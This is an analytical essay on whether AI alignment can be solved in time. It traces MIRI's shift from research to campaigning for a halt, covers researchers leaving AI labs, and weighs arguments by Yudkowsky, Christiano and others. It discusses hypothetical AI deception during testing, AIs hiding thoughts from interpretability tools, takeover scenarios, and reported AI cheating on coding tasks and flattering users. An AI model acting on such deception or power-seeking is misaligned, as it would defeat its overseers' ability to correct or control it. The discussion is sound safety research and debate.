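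Taken literally, a rule that forbids anything less than perfectly safe forbids every available option, so it gives no reason to prefer a ban on superintelligence. A ban could fail if somebody broke it in secret. The same problem arises with nuclear weapons, since nobody can be certain of avoiding extinction whether people keep them or give them up.

A better version of the premise is that risk accumulates. Yampolskiy says that people cannot *permanently* control a superintelligence, and a small risk repeated forever becomes a large one. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% every year, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of lasting five thousand. But these figures assume the risk stays constant. If it starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the total chance of catastrophe never exceeds about 18%. That is still a terrible risk, and many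 people would refuse it, but their reason would be its size, and undecidability doesn't show where the risk starts or whether it falls.

Ellen and Landry try to show that the danger grows, and if they are right about self-sufficient machinery, they have a case for never building it. Yampolskiy's theorems do not give him such a case, and the policies he recommends are more moderate than his conclusion. He suggests considering limited moratoriums and partial bans on certain types of AI, and investigating collections of narrow systems in place of one all-powerful system. He also wants more money and effort for safety research, because people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts even if it never becomes completely safe. That is a good reason to fund the research, provided partial safety is worth having.

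## How researchers and organisations turned from technical work to campaigning for a halt

Yampolskiy, who doubts that alignment is possible, still wants more safety research. MIRI's leaders think an alignment method is possible, but they have cut back their safety research and now campaign for a worldwide halt. So people's views on whether alignment is possible don't reliably predict what they do about it. Most of those who have started campaigning or quit AI companies give reasons to do with time, politics or the companies' behaviour.

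### MIRI's first twenty years

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. In MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recalls that the founders assumed a mind more intelligent than a human would also be more moral. Yudkowsky dropped this assumption after looking into what he called the Friendly AI problem, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

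From about 2006 to 2012, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) mostly built communities of people interested in clear reasoning and in threats to humanity's survival. In 2013 it took its present name and concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would pursue goals, make decisions and reason about itself. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to new, engineering-heavy projects. Spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when the team was at its largest. That December, Nate Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there.

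MIRI kept its research private by default, for fear of helping somebody build superintelligence sooner, so outsiders can't check whether its projects ran into one of the universal objections or into ordinary research problems. One employee, speaking personally in the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraising post, called agent foundations a clear success whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency, but said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, though it had been the right bet. Another commenter complained that until about 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky thought symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules, was a likelier route to general AI than neural networks, and that he has never explained why he changed his mind. If that is right, MIRI may have spent some of those years preparing for the wrong kind of AI. Either way, its failure is much weaker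 evidence about the methods it didn't try than about the ones it did.

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting some research on a smaller scale, and writing up its views. Yudkowsky's list of lethalities and Soares's essay on the sharp left turn both date from this period. They are the best-known statements of the objections to every alignment method, and they appeared after MIRI had lost hope in its main research programme but before it had decided to campaign.

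On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky began by saying humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment, "or even try very hard". The second half of that complaint is about effort and needs no theorem or thought experiment to support it.

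### Less hope in research, more hope in governments

In 2023 MIRI made policy its first priority, followed by public communication to support that work, and then research. In MIRI's update, Bourgon attributes the change to less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hope that the public and governments would listen. Until then, MIRI had put more hope in alignment research, even though the field had made so little progress, because an international agreement seemed so obviously difficult to negotiate and enforce.

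The first change was partly a reaction to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected and made them think general AI might need few further breakthroughs. MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median forecast for artificial general intelligence was nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, with one outlier at 52.

The second was a reaction to the public. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and his article was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking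 everyone for their probability of doom.

The universal objections explain only part of this shift. Yudkowsky had called Friendly AI impossible in 2008, in his weaker sense of the word, but MIRI kept trying to achieve it for another twelve years, so that belief alone can't explain why the strategy changed in 2023. Losing hope in its research programme in 2020 led MIRI to regroup, but it started campaigning only about three years later, prompted by the public's reaction. In 2022, Soares still thought worldwide regulation was politically out of reach.

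But the objections explain why nine years seemed so short. Researchers who expected to solve alignment in five years would not abandon their work because general AI was nine years away. Bourgon writes that the situation is dire mainly because people understand far too little about aligning smarter-than-human systems, and because most of the field works on side issues or assumes away the core difficulties. Soares reached the same conclusion in his survey.

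MIRI consistently presents this as a problem of present knowledge and limited time. In *The Problem* (2025), Rob Bensinger and colleagues at MIRI expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. At the end of 2024, MIRI said that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". In this report's terms, these are the known-method claim and the in-time claim, respectively.

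Money is not an obvious motive for the change. In the same 2024 statement, MIRI said it did not know whether the funders of its alignment research would also support campaigning, though it thought the new message might be easier to fund because it was simpler.

Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. If research has a 1% chance of succeeding in time and a campaign has a 3% chance of securing a halt, the campaign is the better choice, even though it will almost certainly fail. But someone who shared all of MIRI's beliefs about alignment and thought a halt slightly less achievable could reasonably go back to research.

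### What MIRI wants a halt for

MIRI wants governments to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them away from malicious or careless users. In a footnote to the 2024 update, Bourgon says that MIRI would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. MIRI's communications strategy, published later that year, makes the same point in a footnote. Never developing superintelligence would be a tragedy only if a safe one were possible, so the footnotes imply that MIRI thinks it is.

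According to another footnote to the MIRI update, Soares and Yudkowsky both believe that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence. They would first make people smarter, for example by running copies of human brains on computers, and leave the problem to the smarter people, which makes the wait sound much longer. Bourgon adds that people at MIRI differ in how much hope they have for technical alignment, so this is not an official position.

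The claim in the footnote is stronger than the ones in their essays, and it changes what a halt would have to achieve before it could safely end. If today's researchers are not clever enough to solve alignment, a pause that only gives them ten more years will achieve little. The claim is compatible with Yudkowsky's 2022 view that people could solve alignment with a century and unlimited retries, because people with only one critical try may need to be much cleverer than people who can learn from every failure.

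Bourgon also sees a practical advantage in enhancing human minds, because success is easier to recognise and the risks are far lower, whereas officials would struggle to decide when AI development could safely resume.

Lisa Thiergart, one of the MIRI staff who commented on the update, recorded her disagreement with the new strategy in another footnote. She agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pressing for regulation, but thought that in the longer run it was best at research. She wanted more experimental work and more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and sound ways of measuring whether a system meets them. She thought that well-grounded technical arguments aimed at government scientists and company decision-makers were scarcer than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She expected more from persuading the companies and building a scientific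 consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

Thiergart disagreed about what MIRI was good at and how quickly governments would act, but none of this disputes the danger or the difficulty of alignment. Her forecast has held up at least on a halt, since MIRI was still asking for one nearly three years later. MIRI also took up some of the work she wanted. Its Technical Governance Team, which started in 2024, does technical research on how to stop AI rather than how to align it, such as how inspectors could monitor the computer chips used for advanced AI.

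### MIRI's campaign up to late 2026

The MIRI communications strategy has a plain objective, "Shut it Down". MIRI feared that the usual political bargaining would reduce any law to an ineffective compromise, so it decided to state its full view bluntly and accept that it would lose some invitations. It also made a less dramatic request, asking governments and companies to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development if they later decided to.

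In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone. The governance team published a research agenda centred on the off switch. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without such risks.

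MIRI became more willing to take part in protests too. In 2024 it said it would not invest in them, though individual staff might attend. MIRI's March 2026 newsletter advertised a march in San Francisco at which Soares planned to speak. The marchers wanted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to commit to pausing frontier research if every other major lab did the same. Soares, Yudkowsky and other researchers had also briefed Senator Bernie Sanders. By the summer, MIRI was running a daily news service called AI StopWatch and had published an article in *The Hill* urging the US government to lead a global halt.

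MIRI's budget reflects its shift from technical work to campaigning. For 2026, it expected to spend about $8 million, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, most of it on governance. It still does a small amount of alignment research in-house. A reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter had objected that a pause is only useful if people do something with the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not want to sponsor that work. The reply was that it still sponsored some. MIRI could fairly add that other groups can do the research if they get the time, while few organisations were asking governments for a full halt. But MIRI's own condition for ending a halt is a drastic improvement in understanding, so someone has to fund the research needed to achieve it.

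By late 2026 MIRI was delivering the same message to a much larger audience. In an autumn post, it cited calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees. Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed a new policy statement by Aaron Scher on MIRI's behalf. According to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), Soares said in October that humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left, and he had stopped saving for retirement because of his pessimism.

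### Leaving because of racing and company conduct

The other well-known researchers and organisations that turned to campaigning in recent years based their arguments mostly on what companies were doing, rather than on objections to alignment methods.

Andrea Miotti started the campaign group ControlAI after working on policy at Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy and others founded in 2022 to do alignment research. ControlAI's campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence because experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, from September 2026, urged governments to act at once instead of waiting for another warning shot.

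A month earlier, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) had based its case on company conduct. OpenAI had announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework, in one of its models. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed such thresholds. This is a good reason to distrust OpenAI's promises, but it would not apply to a better-run company. ControlAI's demand is as strong as MIRI's, and this argument for it does not depend on an objection to every alignment method.

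Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He was not an alignment researcher. In his resignation thread, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first.

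Coxon left because of the race, and because private companies were deciding whether to run it. He also argued that a hurried attempt at alignment "should require extraordinary confidence" that no better course is available, and asked researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind. These are worries about haste and present ignorance, and more time could relieve both. Consistent with this, he was optimistic about agreements between American labs to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

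Anthropic's positions show how racing affects even a company that takes the danger seriously. In June 2026 it said that the world would benefit from the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research could keep up. Yet *'They're playing with our lives'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic had removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. The two positions are consistent if a pause is worthwhile only when competitors join in, reasoning that Coxon decided he could no longer work under.

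Coxon's resignation drew enormous attention, and company chiefs' calls for a slowdown drew more, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81*. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, is a useful sceptic because he accepts that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of lab employees agree with him. But he also thinks that many of these employees, especially at Anthropic, have lost touch with the outside world, and that the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing. If he is right about the atmosphere inside the labs, the shared worry of a thousand employees is weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgments would be.

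Some people left AI companies but continued doing technical work. Shortly before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems for danger. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blames competition rather than any particular company. He says it pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety because falling behind is too damaging.

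Yoshua Bengio went further and asked others to leave. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that underlies modern AI. On 8 October 2026 he published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He began by admitting that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to go on doing work he loved. He had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that somebody else would fix it in time, which he called motivated reasoning. People inside the companies may well be making the same mistake, but showing that someone has a motive for a belief does not show that the belief is false.

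Two weeks earlier, Bengio had told the UN Security Council that the companies offered "no convincing technical solutions" to risks they admitted, and that they were locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He was criticising the race and the methods the companies have now, not arguing that every method must fail. He leads LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to build advanced AI that is trustworthy by design, which suggests he does not think alignment is hopeless. The Korea Times reports that LawZero has CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). Bengio also wants treaties and guardrails like those for nuclear weapons.

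### Granting the difficulty and staying in technical work

When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to find one. He thus accepts the known-method claim outright and comes close to accepting the in-time claim. Yet he stayed at Anthropic, saying only that he believes the company is trying its best.

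In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list of lethalities, Paul Christiano also agreed that AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking power from humanity, and that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties. He disagreed about how much people can learn beforehand. He argued that even if there is only one critical try, researchers can first run many experiments on systems too weak to overpower anyone, and he expected AI systems to become useful for alignment research before they became able to take over.

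Christiano disagrees with MIRI mainly about whether lessons from experiments on weaker systems will carry over to superintelligence. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, few of them will. Christiano expects enough to carry over to make the experiments worth doing. Hubinger's work suggests he believes something similar, since his team's experiments on today's models would be of little use if their results stopped applying to superintelligence.

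Suppose two researchers agree that nobody has a workable alignment method now. One thinks five more years of experiments have a 40% chance of producing one, and the other thinks 2%. The first has a strong reason to continue with technical research, while the second should probably look for other work. Evidence about whether alignment results on weaker models still hold on stronger ones might narrow their disagreement. Arguing about whether today's methods fail will not, because they already agree on that.

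To justify working inside a frontier company, a researcher must also believe that the work does more good there than elsewhere. Christiano's argument does not show this, because researchers can run experiments at a university or a non-profit. The usual defence is that if careful people stop, less careful people will take the lead. Coxon, Benton and Bengio all reject that reasoning, or at least no longer think it sufficient, though Benton and Bengio still think technical work is worth doing.

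People with confidence in alignment research can also support a pause. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) estimated in November that without a slowdown, superintelligence would probably arrive around early 2028. He accepts that the leading company might solve alignment in the rush before then. But he thinks that in many of the cases where it doesn't, avoiding catastrophe would take a pause or a severe slowdown within six to twelve months. He therefore wants most non-technical people in AI safety to press for one, and some researchers to keep working on alignment in case that effort fails. Christiano also went on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that month to warn how fast AI was advancing, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #195*.

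## Whether an unanswered objection shows that alignment will fail

Someone who accepts that no known alignment method works can still expect alignment to succeed, because researchers may find a better method before anyone builds superintelligence. To expect failure, they need a reason to think researchers won't find one in time. Pessimists mainly argue that people can't learn enough before the first critical try, and that researchers have already searched for years without success. Critics have disputed both arguments.

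### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their 2025 book for general readers and made much of their case through parables. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues state MIRI's position more formally. Taken together, the two give this argument:

1. AI progress will not stop at human ability.
2. A superintelligence will very probably act to bring about goals.
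3. Training with anything like present methods will not give it the goals its makers wanted.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.
5. Engineers can test an alignment method only before AI is able to overpower humanity, but the method has to work afterwards, on the first try.
6. No present method would work afterwards.
7. Therefore, if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.
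8. Somebody may well build it with such methods.
9. Therefore, governments should stop the work until people have better methods.

For the first premise, MIRI points to the game of Go, where programs went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best within a year. For the third, the book's online supplement gives the example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. The AI might care about red barns, but it might instead like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from the owner, since any of these could have led it to paint the barn. The difference would matter only once the AI could do something else.

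The fifth premise is what the book calls the gap between before and after, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider the central difficulty. The chapter on it is titled "A Cursed Problem", according to the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 10*.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, defended the book against a review by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog. He distinguishes the title claim (step 7) from two other claims in the book: that humanity may plausibly build superintelligence with something like modern methods, and that it should take dramatic action to stop. The book calls the title claim "an easy call", but Harms says that whether humanity will build superintelligence soon is not an easy call.

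This distinction matters because the title claim is only about present methods. It combines the known-method claim with the premise that failure would be fatal. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of catastrophe if somebody builds a strong superintelligence without any alignment breakthroughs. Someone could accept that figure and still be hopeful if they expected the breakthroughs to come first. The in-time claim rules out this hope, and it needs its own support.

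### What people can learn before the first critical try

Christiano's 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list of lethalities, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, applies to the same gap. Christiano accepts that there is only one critical try, but says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the separate claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. For instance, they can build small models of alignment failures and try to meet interpretability standards that nobody can meet yet.

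Yudkowsky warns, for example, that an AI may behave well only to deceive its programmers, which would hide other problems until it was too late. Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, people die anyway, so the hidden problems make no difference. If they solve it, they can see the other problems and work on them.

Christiano also doubts that an alignment method will have to survive one enormous jump in intelligence, as it would in Soares's sharp left turn. Companies can keep training a system as it becomes more capable, so each step may be fairly small. He prefers animal breeding to natural selection as an analogy, because breeders choose what they want. He thinks that if careful people bred humans for friendliness and kept checking the results, the friendliness would plausibly last until the humans were far more capable than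 anyone alive now.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, answers that he never denied people could learn from weaker systems, and that the question is whether they can learn enough. A commenter defending him compares this to a painter who asks whether this month's sales will cover the rent and is told that selling pictures brings in money, which doesn't answer the question.

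Yudkowsky's examples are projects that failed despite a great deal of preparation. In 1982 NASA sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander, which had been working on Mars for six years. The update was for the battery, but it overwrote the program that aimed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive the updates NASA needed to fix the mistake. France built the Maginot Line after studying the First World War, and left the Ardennes forest lightly defended because its generals thought the Germans would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through. The German battalions crossed one after another, too quickly for France to rebuild its defences in between.

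He also gives the example of lending money. Lending a man ten dollars can't show whether he is safe with a billion, because a thief also has good reason to return the ten. Similarly, an AI that can't yet overpower anyone may have good reasons to behave, and those reasons may disappear once it can.

These examples show that gradual change and earlier experience don't guarantee success, but they don't show that failure is likely. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, Viking 1, succeeded. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that the German army also had only one try at conquering France in 1940, and it succeeded. Yudkowsky would reply that NASA understood the physics of spaceflight, whereas AI companies barely understand how their systems think. He says good engineers succeed at one-shot projects partly by refusing the ones they don't understand, as an aerospace engineer would refuse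 to design a contagious virus that stops ageing. That reply is strong, but it makes the pessimism depend at least as much on how little people understand AI as on the number of tries.

The researcher Sam Marks, another critic of the list of lethalities, restated his view in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He thinks each new level of AI capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that preparation with weaker AIs can reduce that chance substantially. The process ends, in his view, either in catastrophe or when people can hand over to AIs that will manage the rest properly. With five such levels, for example, a 20% risk at each would give humanity a 33% chance of getting through them all. If preparation cut each risk to 5%, the chance would be 77%. Marks and Yudkowsky agree that the last test can't be done safely. They disagree about how large the risks are, with and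 without preparation, and analogies to spacecraft and forts can't settle that.

Christiano's criticism weakens the claim that alignment won't be solved in time, since informative experiments bring a method closer. It doesn't affect the claim that alignment is impossible, because no experiment can find a method that doesn't exist. Christiano also warns that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, even if it makes less difference to the science.

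### Methods whose details nobody has chosen yet

Christiano also complains that Yudkowsky moves too quickly from "this technique does not solve the problem" to "research on this technique will not help". For example, Yudkowsky objects to using interpretability tools in training, because an AI may learn to hide its bad thoughts from the tools instead of giving them up. But researchers could use the tools only for inspection. A tool that caught half of all deceptive plans wouldn't make a superintelligence safe, but it could help researchers learn which kinds of training produce deception, and so find a better method sooner.

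His most general point is about existential quantifiers, the logician's term for "there is at least one". Interpretability is less a single method than a family of possible methods, which differ in what the tool looks for, when engineers use it and what they do if it finds something. The research succeeds if at least one member of the family works. Let v stand for a version of the method, and S(v) mean that it survives the objection. A critic who finds a flaw in today's version, v₀, has shown this:

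- not S(v₀)

To show that the whole line of research will fail, the critic needs something much stronger:

- for every v, not S(v)

The second statement covers versions that nobody has designed yet, including those that future researchers will design after learning exactly what was wrong with v₀. Inventors of the electric lamp had the same advantage. In 1878 it was easy to show that lamps with platinum filaments failed too soon to be useful, but the next year Thomas Edison's team got much better results from carbonised thread. (Edison could also afford to burn out a great many lamps.)

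Christiano thinks Yudkowsky readily accepts this kind of reasoning when it favours the AI. Yudkowsky argues that he doesn't have to say how a superintelligence would get around a safeguard, because there is probably at least one way and a clever enough AI would find it. Christiano considers this a fair argument, but says the same reasoning should apply to future researchers. At least one version of a method may work, and clever people may find it, even though nobody can describe it today. A superintelligence may be much better than people at finding what it needs, but Christiano sees this as a difference of degree.

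Researchers still need one version that works against every strategy the AI might try, while the AI needs only one strategy that defeats that version, and it can choose after they do. Christiano's partial answer is that people who want to solve alignment certainly exist, but an AI that wants to cause trouble exists only if those people have already failed at a large part of the job. If a version works by giving the AI good aims in the first place, nobody will be looking for a strategy that defeats it.

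The point about quantifiers by itself counts only against the claim that alignment is impossible. Even if a working version exists, researchers may not find it before the deadline. To reject the claim that they won't find one in time, Christiano also needs a forecast of how fast they will learn. He acknowledges this when he asks critics to consider whether an objection will stay hard to overcome as people learn more.

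He adds that alignment can succeed in many ways and only one of them has to work. If five methods each had a 30% chance of working, and their chances were independent, all five would fail only about 17% of the time. But an objection that applies to every method is a reason to doubt that their chances are independent. If the sharp left turn would defeat one method, it would probably defeat the others too, and the chance that all five fail could be close to 70%.

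Harms finds the same mistake in Bentham's Bulldog's estimate. The blogger gives humanity five chances to avoid catastrophe: a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, 70% that ordinary training aligns it, 70% that more sophisticated methods align it if ordinary training fails, 60% that people notice the danger and shut the AI down, and 20% that it can't defeat humanity. Catastrophe requires all five to fail, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

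Harms argues that each failure should make the remaining ways of avoiding catastrophe look less likely to work. If ordinary training has failed, alignment has turned out to be hard, so other methods are also less likely to succeed. If the chances of better methods working and of a timely shutdown both fall to 30%, the risk of catastrophe rises to about 11%. Bentham's Bulldog replies that he did account for the earlier failures, so the remaining dispute is whether he did so enough. He calls the risk "totally fucking insane" even at 2.6%.

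### Whether the theory can be tested

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares predict how superintelligent AIs will behave but make no testable predictions about weaker ones. If both friendly and hostile behaviour fit the theory, no observation can count against it until it is too late to matter. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have an interest in the answer because they founded Mechanize, and they write that the company's critics say its work will destroy the world.

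The book says that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to seem friendly and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies are consistent with both generosity and a plan to poison everyone, but nobody should believe there is such a plan without specific evidence.

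They are right about the colleague, but the reason is that people already know a lot about colleagues. Poisoners are extremely rare, and bringing cookies doesn't change the odds that a colleague is one, since a poisoner and a kind person might both do it. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligences. If a safe AI and a dangerous one would behave equally well while weak, good behaviour doesn't change the odds that an AI is dangerous either, but people disagree about what those odds were to begin with. Barnett and colleagues start from human motives, while Yudkowsky and Soares start from the enormous range of goals a mind could have.

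They have a better case against how the book's supplement uses evidence. The supplement lists six kinds of misbehaviour by AI systems, including cheating on coding tasks and flattering users, as signs of alien drives. But if misbehaviour is evidence for the theory, good behaviour must be at least slight evidence against it. Suppose a dangerous AI would misbehave in a certain test half the time and a safe one 10% of the time. Misbehaviour would multiply the odds that the AI is dangerous by five, and a clean result would cut them by nearly half. Pessimists can say that clean results are weak evidence because a clever AI recognises tests, but they still have to count those results along with the failures.

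Barnett and colleagues also say that the six kinds of misbehaviour look human, not alien. They argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares apparently would, should accept AIs with similar morals. One reader replied that a single superintelligent human would be dangerous too, simply because that person would want different things from everyone else. That seems right, so the argument for danger doesn't depend on AIs having alien motives.

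They object to the evolution analogy on the grounds that natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They think training is more like raising a child, who will predictably condemn lending at interest if everyone around them does. Another reader answered that adjusting every connection isn't the same as controlling the result, because engineers choose only a fairly simple score and a simple rule for improving it, and the rule makes all the detailed changes.

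A theory that makes no early predictions deserves less confidence than one that has passed tests, but that doesn't make it false. The optimistic theory is also untested on the most important question, because nobody can test beforehand whether an AI that behaves well while weak will still behave well when it could take over. Showing that the pessimistic theory is unfalsifiable would lower confidence that present methods would fail, but it would give no separate reason to expect a better method.

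Barnett and colleagues argue that AI can be made safer through iteration, which bears on whether alignment will be solved in time. Engineers made cars and planes safer by building them and fixing what went wrong. OpenAI made its models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 much more controllable in the same way, without discovering a general solution to alignment. They see no sharp line between a helpless AI and one that could conquer the world, because there are many levels of power in between. Microsoft, for example, has an intermediate level of power, since nobody could easily switch it off but it couldn't wipe out humanity. If AIs pass through this middle range, Barnett and colleagues expect people to see problems and correct them.

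This would help if the AIs spent long enough in the middle range, and if their failures there resembled the later ones. The book compares AIs to dragons that their owners try to enslave, and predicts that the fully grown dragons will act together to roast their owners, however slowly the dragons grew up. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody knows how dragons mature. That is fair, but nobody knows how superintelligences mature either, and GPT-5 tests only the early part of the process. People would also have to act on what they saw, and recent incidents with AI agents have tested whether they do.

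Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related criticism in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He says that people who think AI will inevitably seek power mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. He says one of the argument's hidden assumptions is that an AI will pursue a single narrow goal with complete consistency, and that the AIs companies have built don't behave this way.

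Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), collects several answers. Yudkowsky says pessimists often describe an AI that wants only paperclips because one goal is easier to explain, but an AI that wants paperclips, staples and a hundred other things would be just as dangerous. Mowshowitz adds that power is useful for almost any set of goals. These answers address how many goals an AI has but not how consistently it pursues them. An AI that pursued its goals as inconsistently as most people do might never try to take over. Mowshowitz expects such inconsistency to disappear as AIs become more capable, but this is a forecast that Amodei can reasonably doubt.

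Harlan Stewart objects that Amodei reverses the burden of proof. Stewart thinks a company should have to show that its project won't destroy the world, rather than leaving critics to prove that it will. He also finds it odd that Amodei predicts superhuman minds within a few years yet suggests that this leaves enough time for trial and error. Amodei does accept a more moderate argument, that capable, coherent and poorly controlled AIs are plausible and could threaten humanity's existence. He denies that theory shows alignment is certain to fail, but he doesn't conclude that it will succeed.

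### Handing the problem to AI researchers

Even if people can't solve alignment in time, AI systems might do it for them. In his 2022 reply, Christiano argued that by the time AI systems could double the overall pace of AI research, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. He expected this help to come before AIs could take over.

The AIs wouldn't need to be cleverer than human researchers, since a company can run many copies of an AI, each working faster than a person. Soares thought MIRI's style of research would take a handful of people about a century. If a handful means ten, that is a thousand years of one person's work. A thousand AI copies thinking ten times as fast as a person would do as much in about five weeks. This assumes the copies can divide up the work. If each discovery depends on the one before, extra copies don't help, and a century of thought would still take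 ten years at that speed.

Yudkowsky, whom Harms quotes from a podcast, objects that people won't be able to tell an AI's good answers from its bad ones. An AI might propose an alignment method and correctly predict how a system built with it will behave while too weak to be dangerous, yet the system could still kill its operators once they make it stronger. Yudkowsky adds that people have argued for a decade about whether he or Christiano is right, though both are honest and human, and that judging an alien mind that might be lying would be even harder.

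Christiano thinks this is far too pessimistic, because in almost every field it is much easier to check a solution than to find one. Harms replies that a check must cover the whole solution when something may be trying to exploit the gaps. A bank that has checked 90% of the code from an untrustworthy contractor can't assume its money is 90% safe. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people could first verify that the AI doing the research is aligned, but Harms points out that anyone able to do that would already have solved the problem.

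How much AIs can help with alignment research therefore depends on the kind of work they do. People can check a mathematical proof line by line, and they can test a lie detector on models that they have taught to lie. They can't directly check a prediction that a method will still work on a system far more capable than any that exists. AIs could produce a lot of checkable work and still leave people to make the most important judgement themselves. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who puts most of his hope in AI help notes that handing alignment research over to AIs could itself count as the first critical try.

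AI researchers would speed up capabilities research as well as alignment research. If they make both ten times faster, superintelligence arrives in a tenth of the time, and no more alignment research gets done before then. The argument weakens the in-time claim only if alignment research speeds up more, perhaps because companies assign most of their AI researchers to it for a while. If the impossibility claim is true, AI researchers can't find a method either, though they might prove that none exists.

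### How much past failure should count

Harms says that MIRI's pessimism comes from "many years of throwing huge amounts of effort into looking for solutions" and finding none. Christiano says that society has spent very little effort on the problem, and that MIRI would probably make little progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for corrigibility, the quality of accepting correction and shutdown. Christiano considers this little evidence that corrigibility is unworkable.

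Both could be right about the amount of effort, because a few people can work very hard on a problem that the rest of the world ignores. The important factor is how likely that effort was to succeed if the problem was solvable in time. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much difference this makes.

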